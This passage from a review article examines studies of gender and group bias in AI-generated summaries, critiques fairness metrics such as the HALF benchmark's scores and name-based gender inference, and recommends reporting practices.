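The abstractive summaries by BART and GPT-3.5 were closer to men's reflections than to women's by all four formulas. The human and extractive summaries were closer to women's by three formulas and to men's by the fourth, so Baghel and colleagues found no clear bias in them. The fourth formula does little to distinguish the kinds of summary, because it put all of them closer to men's reflections.

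The gender gaps are also much smaller than the gap between AI and human abstractive summaries. The AI summaries were further than the human ones from everyone's reflections, and the difference was only slightly larger for women's.

Baghel and colleagues looked for the topics that contributed most to the lean towards men. The abstractive summaries included too little about specific computing concepts, such as search trees, which women had raised more often, and too much about teamwork and assignments, which men had raised more often.

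This is almost the reverse of what the topic model found about men's and women's interests. For example, design projects were among the topics most typical of women in the model, but in the later analysis they were a topic on which BART over-represented men. This is probably because the model took the course into account, while the later analysis pooled all the courses. Men wrote 65% of the engineering reflections, so a topic common in engineering can look typical of men even if women in those classes raised it just as often.

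The average distances also combine all the courses, so the lean may partly reflect which courses the models summarised best. However, the human summaries covered the same lectures and showed no clear lean, so the mix of courses can explain the result only if the models summarised some courses worse than people did.

BART learned from human summaries but probably didn't acquire the bias from them. The bias may instead arise because abstractive models replace details with general themes. A student's question about deleting a node from a search tree is more easily lost than a remark about group work, so any group that asks more detailed questions would be underrepresented. An extractive summary avoids this by keeping some of the questions as the students wrote them.

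### Measuring shares in abstractive summaries

Counting authors is easy when a summary copies whole tweets, but one sentence of an abstractive summary may combine what several people wrote. In *Fair Abstractive Summarization of Diverse Perspectives*, Zhang and colleagues estimate each group's share by matching the summary to the group's writing. Their simplest method looks up each word of the summary in the source and credits the group that used it, or both groups if both did. Two other methods use language models to compare meaning.

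They then calculate two main scores. The **Binary Unfair Rate** is the percentage of summaries in which at least one group's share is below 80% of its share in the source. The **Unfair Error Rate** measures the size of the shortfall. For one summary of writing by *r* groups, it is:

(1 ÷ r) × the sum of max(0, source share − summary share) over all groups

Suppose women wrote 60% of a source and men wrote 40%, but the summary's shares are 70% and 30%. Men's 30% share is below 32% (80% of 40%), so the summary counts as unfair. The Unfair Error Rate is (0 + 10) ÷ 2, or 5 percentage points. With two groups, this rate is always half the total variation distance.

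If the summary's shares were 66% women and 34% men, it would count as fair, because 34% is above the 32% limit. But it would fail the 80% rule that Dash and colleagues use, because women's share would be 1.10 times its source value and men's 0.85 times, and 0.85 ÷ 1.10 is 0.77, which is below 0.80.

Zhang and colleagues tested general language models on six collections, including the Claritin tweets. The table gives the range across eight models, averaged over the three matching methods.

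| Collection | Groups | Binary Unfair Rate | Unfair Error Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claritin tweets | Men and women | 62–68% | 9.1–10.5 |
| US election tweets | 3 political leanings | 79–87% | 6.4–8.7 |
| Yelp reviews | 3 kinds of sentiment | 36–46% | 2.8–5.4 |
| Amazon reviews | 5 ratings | 74–84% | 5.1–8.4 |
| Supreme Court hearings | 3–10 speakers | 95–98% | 4.6–8.8 |
| Public debates | 2–10 speakers | 84–91% | 6.0–9.0 |

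The Binary Unfair Rate is hard to compare between collections, because a summary that must represent many groups has more ways to fail. Nearly every summary of a court hearing counts as unfair, although the average shortfall per speaker is modest.

On the Claritin tweets, about two-thirds of the summaries were unfair, but not consistently to women. Measured by word matching, about a fifth of GPT-3.5's summaries under-represented women and a similar proportion under-represented men. These errors largely cancelled out across the summaries, but someone who read only one would still often get an unbalanced account.

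Depending on the matching method, 92–95% of human-written summaries of Amazon reviews were unfair, compared with 68–93% of GPT-3.5's. A summary that closely matches a human-written one may therefore still be unbalanced.

Adding a definition of fairness to GPT-3.5's prompt lowered the share of unfair summaries of Claritin tweets (the Binary Unfair Rate) from 51% to 47%, as measured by word matching. But the published figures imply that the summaries also began to lean slightly towards one gender, with the difference between men's and women's average shortfalls growing from about 0.3 percentage points to 2.

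Training may work better than prompting. The method in *Improving Fairness of Large Language Models in Multi-document Summarization* (2025) removes some of one group's texts from the source to produce skewed summaries, then trains the model to prefer fairer ones. The paper reports better fairness than earlier methods without a loss of relevance or factual accuracy.

### Life stories with the narrator's identity stated

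Summarising involves interpretation even when the source has only one author. Subbiah and colleagues used 154 interviews in which Americans divided their lives into chapters. Three small open models summarised each interview and listed the narrator's core values. The researchers then repeated the test with a sentence added to the prompt that correctly identified the narrator as a Black woman, Black man, white woman or white man.

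For each value, they took the share of interviews in which the model listed that value when given this sentence, and subtracted the share when the sentence was left out. The interviews stayed the same, so any systematic change must come from the stated identity.

All three models listed "self-awareness", "growth" or "personal growth" less often for Black men once the prompt stated their identity. Llama 3.1 8B listed "hard work" more often for white men and less often for white women. Llama 3.2 3B listed "perseverance" less often for Black women.

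The result for Black men is the most convincing because it appears in every model. Subbiah and colleagues tested 20 common values for four groups and three models, or 240 combinations, so at least a dozen would probably look significant by chance. They also describe many of their effects as small and say some of the models may still be good enough to use.

Leaving out the narrator's identity does not remove all the differences, since a life story usually reveals it. The psychology researchers mentioned earlier rated summaries written without the extra sentence and found gender stereotypes more often in summaries of men's stories (25–33%, depending on the model) than of women's (8–12%). They also found that models omitted painful events, including a brother's death, whatever the narrator's group. The gender finding is tentative because they read only eight interviews.

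### Whether gender can stand in for opinion

Balancing authors by gender protects opinions only if men and women hold different ones. The evidence that they do varies with the subject. Dash and colleagues' annotators thought men's and women's tweets mostly expressed different views. In the #MeToo collection, most women supported the movement, while many men complained of its side effects. Among the science students, however, the differences were slight.

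Dash and colleagues acknowledge that balancing can backfire when the members of one group agree with each other and the members of the other do not. Suppose 50 men say a drug works, while 50 women report ten different side effects, with five women reporting each. A ten-tweet summary with equal shares would contain five tweets saying the drug works and at most five of the side effects. A summary organised by opinion could use one tweet to say the drug works and the other nine for side effects. Men would have only a tenth of the tweets, but their one opinion would still be included.

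The equal-coverage measure in *Coverage-based Fairness in Multi-document Summarization* handles this case better than a count of authors. It removes repeated statements from the summary, then calculates, for each group, the average share of the remaining statements that a person's text supports. The summary with equal numbers of tweets has six distinct statements. Each man's text supports one of the six, or 17%, while the average for women is 8% because half of their texts support none. In the summary organised by opinion, the figures are almost equal, at 10% for men and 9% for women.

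An abstractive summary can also state how common each opinion is. For example, "Half the users said it worked" represents the men's view in proportion without repeating it.

Choosing the most typical tweets from each gender can also hide disagreement within each group. If most women support a movement and a few oppose it, the women's half of the summary may contain only supporters. The summary would be balanced by gender but would make men and women look more divided than they are.

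Studies can instead measure opinions directly. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) collected 1,000 opinions on each of two questions, about tariffs and about how AI changes people's lives, and asked participants whether they considered their own view a minority one. Every model represented minority views less well than other views. Comparing summaries by gender could miss this difference if men and women held minority views equally often.

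*AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale* (2026) cites similar evidence and adds that the order of the contributions can affect the summary. Anyone summarising a public consultation could test for this by shuffling the contributions and comparing the summaries.

Opinions are harder to label than gender, though, and people may disagree about whether two opinions are distinct. Gender also matters when men's and women's experiences differ, as they may with a drug's side effects. A summary of patients' reports should cover the full range of symptoms, and a separate check by gender can show whether the summariser repeatedly omits symptoms that women report.

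## Comparing results across models and studies

*HALF*, the collection of fairness tests from October 2025, is the clearest attempt to compare recent models on a single test of summaries. It tested eight models on the gender-swapped news articles that Steen and Markert built, and reported a word-list score, an inclusion score and a hallucination score for each. Lower is better on all three. The last column combines the three scores on a scale from 0 to 1, where higher is better.

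| Model | Word lists | Inclusion | Hallucination | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 0.012 | 0.048 | 0.500 | 0.43 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.022 | 0.007 | 0.259 | 0.75 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.029 | 0.026 | 0.379 | 0.57 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.030 | 0.010 | 0.450 | 0.54 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.046 | 0.020 | 0.289 | 0.64 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.046 | 0.026 | 0.421 | 0.49 |
| o4-mini | 0.076 | 0.088 | 0.314 | 0.37 |
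| GPT-4.1 | 0.126 | 0.056 | 0.375 | 0.30 |

The three scores rank the models differently. Claude 4 has the best word-list score and the worst hallucination score, and only Llama 3B does well on all three. The rank correlations, calculated from the table, are 0.50 between word lists and inclusion, 0.20 between inclusion and hallucination, and −0.29 between word lists and hallucination. With only eight models, none of these correlations differs significantly from zero.

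### What a score of 0.500 can mean

Claude 4's hallucination score is the highest possible, which means that every invented person whose gender the software identified had the same gender. The score doesn't show which gender that was, though earlier results make men much more likely. It also doesn't depend on how many people Claude invented, so a single one could produce the highest score.

*HALF* gives no counts or confidence intervals for these scores. Each hallucination score in the table could come from 43 or fewer invented people. For example, seven men and one woman would produce GPT-4.1's 0.375, and 19 men and one woman GPT-4.1 mini's 0.450. Larger numbers in the same proportions would give the same scores, but small numbers are plausible. In Steen and Markert's test, Llama-2 70B invented about two people of known gender per 100 summaries. At that rate, the 1,366 summaries each model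 wrote for *HALF* would contain about 29 such people.

Take two imaginary models that each write 1,366 summaries:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| People invented | 2 | 200 |
| Men among them | 2 | 150 |
| Hallucination score | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 95% interval for men's share | 16% to 100% | 68% to 81% |
| Men minus women, per 100 summaries | 0.15 | 7.3 |

Suppose that, in the same number of summaries, Model A invents two people, both men, and Model B invents 200 people, 150 of them men. The evidence of bias is much stronger for Model B, even though the share of men is 50 percentage points above an even split for Model A and only 25 points above for Model B. A model that invented men and women equally often would produce two people of the same gender half the time, but it would almost never produce 150 men out of 200 by chance. Model B also makes 100 times as many errors, and it adds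 100 more men than women to what people read, compared with two more for Model A.

Steen and Markert's results show how much the choice of articles alone can change the score. On a subset of 100 articles, Pegasus trained on CNN/DM scored 0.50, up from 0.38 on all 683 articles, while Llama-2 7B scored 0.17, down from 0.38. Llama-2's drop of 0.21 is nearly as large as the gap between the best and worst models in *HALF*'s table.

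### Differences from the original test

*HALF* reports reusing the original evaluation, but it describes one pair per article, which fits the single-gender set. Steen and Markert measured inclusion and hallucination on the mixed set. The *HALF* prompt also asks for one sentence, while the Llama-2 summaries averaged about 150 tokens or more.

With a tenth as many summaries per model, chance can move a score about three times as far. The interval for Llama-2 13B's inclusion score extended 0.02 on either side, so a comparable interval here could extend 0.06. Because the score can't go below zero, an unbiased model could plausibly get any of the inclusion scores in the table except o4-mini's.

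The researchers also describe the hallucination score as the rate at which a model invents names, and treat Claude 4's result as a sign of poor factual reliability. They conclude from the inclusion score that o4-mini omits demographic references more than other models do. Neither conclusion follows under the original formulas, because both measure only the balance between men and women. A model that named almost nobody could still have an inclusion score of zero. The researchers do appear to have used the original hallucination formula, because no published value exceeds 0.5 and it is hard to believe that Claude invented half the people it named.

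The researchers calculate the combined score by measuring how far each model is from the average of the eight, converting the result to a scale from 0 to 1, and averaging the three scores. A model's combined score therefore depends on which other models took part, and an unreliable hallucination score counts for a third of it. Suppose Claude had invented only two people, both men. Inventing one woman as well would have lowered its hallucination score from 0.500 to 0.167 and moved it from sixth place to second.

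### Whether biased news summaries are a mild harm

*HALF* covers nine uses of language models with 12 datasets. It classes medicine, law, recruitment and mental health as severe (weight 3); education, recommendation and translation as moderate (weight 2); and news summaries and general chatbots as mild (weight 1). News summaries therefore make up 1/27 (3.7%) of the total weight, compared with 8.3% if every dataset counted equally.

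The researchers argue that readers can usually consult the original article or another summary, and that the bias affects perception rather than anything material. A biased news summary is less serious than a wrong diagnosis, but people read summaries to avoid reading the originals. Small distortions can also add up, which is why the researchers rate recommendation systems as moderate even though their users can look elsewhere too. By the same reasoning, news summaries could also be rated moderate.

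The mild rating also shouldn't be applied to summaries in general. The researchers judge severity by whether a harm is reversible, how quickly it occurs and whether it affects vulnerable people. By those criteria, a biased summary of an older person's care record would probably count as severe. They allow ratings to change with the setting, and say they would treat translation as severe in medical settings.

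Weighting changes the overall ranking less than the researchers suggest. They report that it reorders the models substantially, but their "unweighted" totals match each model's score on BBQ alone, multiplied by 100. Averaging all 12 published scores gives Claude 4 an unweighted total of about 61, not 76. With these corrected averages, weighting only swaps the order within two pairs of closely matched models.

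### Errors in guessing gender from names

Of the three scores, only the hallucination score depends on guessing people's gender from their names.

Lockhart, King and Munsch (2023), in *Name-based demographic inference and the unequal distribution of misrecognition*, surveyed 19,924 people who had published social science papers and compared the genders they reported with those assigned by four name-based tools. The most popular tool, genderize.io, was wrong for 4.6% of people overall, but 3.5 times as often for women as for men. It misgendered 43% of Chinese women and 13% of Chinese men. It also misgendered every non-binary person, because its only outputs are "male" and "female".

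*Performance of name-to-gender inference* (Sebo, Shamsi and Wang, 2026) tested three tools on 11,999 marathon finishers who had reported their gender. Using names alone, NamSor failed on 4.8%, genderize.io on 8.0% and Gender API on 8.7%. Errors were far more common for people from Asia than for Europeans; NamSor's error rates were 12.8% and 0.4%, respectively. Gender API labelled 12.1% of women as men and 4.7% of men as women.

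The effect on a hallucination score is easy to estimate. If *m* is the true share of men, *a* the share of women whom the tool labels as men, and *b* the share of men whom it labels as women, then:

measured share of men = *m* × (1 − *b*) + (1 − *m*) × *a*

With Gender API's error rates, an even split would appear as 54% men, giving a score of 0.04 instead of 0. If 90% of the invented people were men, the share would appear as 87%, and the score would fall from 0.40 to 0.37. With genderize.io's error rates for Chinese scholars, an even split would appear as 65% men, giving a score of 0.15. These errors can therefore create a modest apparent bias towards men where none exists, and can also understate a large one.

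Errors in labeling gender can't explain scores as high as Steen and Markert's, however. To make an even split look like 89% men, a tool would have to label at least 78% of women as men. Their program looked people up on Wikipedia before guessing from first names, and that lookup should work well for the public figures that models most often hallucinated.

Names that a tool leaves unlabelled can also distort a result. In *Who Gets Counted?*, Pipal, Wack and Vogel (2026) asked several tools for the gender of 10,000 Chinese names in Latin letters, many of them deliberately ambiguous. Claude Haiku 4.5 agreed with the majority gender for 85.1% of the names it labelled, compared with 70.4% for genderize.io. But Claude labelled only 8.2% of the names, while genderize.io labelled 79.3%. On the 735 names that both labelled, each agreed with the majority gender 85.4% of the time, so Claude's apparent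 advantage came from leaving difficult names unlabelled.

In a separate test on American voters, the same researchers found that Claude more often declined to give a race for older Black people. The labels it did give overstated the age gap between white and Black voters by 6.0 years, when the true gap was 4.3. A count of invented people could be skewed in a similar way if a tool recognised one gender's names more easily, and it could also miss people from some parts of the world. *The Legibility Gap* (2026) reports that one common tool finds a gender for about 90% of Italian, English, German and Nordic names, but for a smaller share of East Asian names.

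### Whether bias tests agree

Other research suggests that the disagreement between *HALF*'s three scores is normal. In *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias*, Goldfarb-Tarrant, Marchant and colleagues (2020) compared bias in word embeddings with bias in the systems built on them and found no reliable correlation across hundreds of trained models.

Lum, Anthis and colleagues (2024), in *Bias in Language Models*, tested seven chat models for links between gender and occupation. They compared three standard tests with three more realistic tasks: writing bedtime stories, user personas and English exercises. Results on the standard tests did not correspond to results on the realistic tasks.

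Even tests of the same type can disagree. In *Why Don't Prompt-Based Fairness Metrics Correlate?*, Zayed, Mordido and colleagues (2024) found that measures that prompt a model and score its answers correlated only weakly with each other, averaging 0.3 for gender and 0.18 for religion. They raised these averages to 0.90 and 0.98 by rewording the prompts and choosing the combination that agreed best. Wording therefore matters a great deal, but the higher figures are partly a result of that selection.

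*HALF* also includes BBQ results, which allows a similar comparison. Claude 4 ranked first on BBQ but sixth on summaries, while Llama 3B ranked seventh on BBQ and first on summaries. The rank correlation between the two tests is −0.56. Eight models are too few to establish an inverse relationship, especially when the summary scores are so uncertain, but these results don't support using BBQ as a substitute for testing summaries.

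Nobody appears to have published a rerun of the swapped-news test on models released in 2026, and more recent work covers other tasks. *Gender bias across LLMs is common and highly heterogeneous* (2026), for example, compares an "inclusivity index" for women and men, and finds a significant difference for Claude Sonnet 4.6 but not for Grok 4.1 Fast or Llama 4 Scout. Because bias tests agree so poorly with each other, we can't infer from these results how those models summarise.

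### The main studies side by side

The reference column gives the result that each study treats as unbiased.

| Study | Source | Group signal | Thing counted | Reference | Models | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liang and colleagues | CNN, Daily Mail and BBC news | Gendered words | Male and female words | Equal shares | 30 language models | No consistent pattern across collections |
| Steen and Markert | Swapped news | Names, pronouns, titles | People kept and invented | Equal odds; equal shares | BART, Pegasus, Llama-2 | Little inclusion bias; 81–94% of invented people male |
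| *HALF* | Swapped news, one pair per article | Names, pronouns, titles | People kept and invented | Equal odds; equal shares | Eight models from 2024–25 | Inclusion 0.007–0.088; hallucination 0.259–0.500 |
| Zhou and Tan | Political news | Presidents' names | Names and descriptions | Same treatment | PreSumm, BART, Pegasus, ProphetNet | Abstractive systems used Trump's name less |
| Ladhak and colleagues | Wikipedia biographies | Names typical of a country | Invented nationalities | Source's nationality | BART, Pegasus | BART: 27% errors for Asian names, 13% for European |
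| AI Forensics | Invented news and ambiguous texts; headlines | Ethnicity, names, pronouns, social traits | Details kept or invented | Same treatment; ambiguity kept | Apple's model, Gemma3-1B | Apple's model kept "white" least and often guessed |
| Rickman | Care records | Names, pronouns, gendered words | Tone and wording | Same treatment | BART, T5, Gemma, Llama 3 | Gemma stressed men's health needs; Llama 3 showed no gap |
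| Huijzer and Chen | Loan, visa and other requests | Gender, age, background | Approvals after summarising | Same treatment | GPT-3.5, GPT-4o | Minimal bias |
| Dash and colleagues | Tweets | Authors' group | Tweets selected | Equal or source shares; 80% rule | Eight extractive systems | Imbalances in varying directions |
| Zhang and colleagues (2023) | Tweets, reviews, debates | Authors' group or opinion | Share of summary | Source shares | Eight language models | 62–68% of Claritin summaries unfair |
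| Baghel and colleagues | Student reflections | Authors' gender | Topics | Equal distance | MatchSum, BART, GPT-3.5 | Abstractive summaries slightly closer to men's |
| Subbiah and colleagues | Life stories | Identity in the prompt | Values listed | Same values without it | Three small open models | Personal growth or self-awareness listed less for Black men |
| *LLMs Do Not See Age* | Medical studies | Patients' age | Age terms | Published abstract | GPT-4.1 nano, Qwen, Longformer | Fewest terms kept for adults |

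### Which differences are real

Differences between models are most convincing when a single study tests the models on the same texts with the same measures. Rickman's comparison of Gemma and Llama 3 meets this standard, as does AI Forensics' finding that Apple's model guesses more often than Gemma3-1B. The two studies' results for Gemma don't conflict, because they tested different generations of it for different faults.

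Many other differences between results come from the studies' methods. Word counts on ordinary news include the skew already in the articles, a skew that Steen and Markert removed. Zhou and Tan swapped presidents rather than genders.

Ladhak and colleagues found invented nationalities in BART's summaries more than twice as often as Gupta and colleagues did, although both studied summaries of the same biographies. This is the clearest unexplained disagreement. The excess of men that Brown and Shokri found may be another, since nobody appears to have checked whether invented people account for it.

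*HALF* and Subbiah and colleagues do agree that Llama 3.1 8B did worse than the smaller Llama 3.2 3B. The 8B model scored higher on all three of *HALF*'s measures and produced more stereotypes in the psychologists' ratings of eight life stories. Subbiah and colleagues suggest that larger models may add a more biased perspective. But *HALF*'s 1B model did worse than the 3B model on every measure, so results did not worsen steadily with size. The 8B model is also from an earlier release than the 3B model, so size is not the only difference between them.

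### What studies should report

Readers could compare results much more easily if each study published:

- the exact model version, its training data for summarising if known, the prompt and the summary length;
- the number of source texts and summaries, and the raw counts for each group, including the direction of any difference;
- how often the fault occurs per 100 summaries, as well as how it is divided between groups;
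- confidence intervals that resample whole source texts, not individual summaries;
- results against both equal shares and source shares, where both make sense;
- how the researchers identified each person's group, how many people they could not label, and the error rate for each group;
- the summaries themselves, so that others can apply a different measure to the same output.

Separate counts of the men and women each model invented would be the most helpful addition to *HALF*'s hallucination scores. They would show whether Claude 4's score of 0.500 reflects a strong bias or a couple of mistakes.
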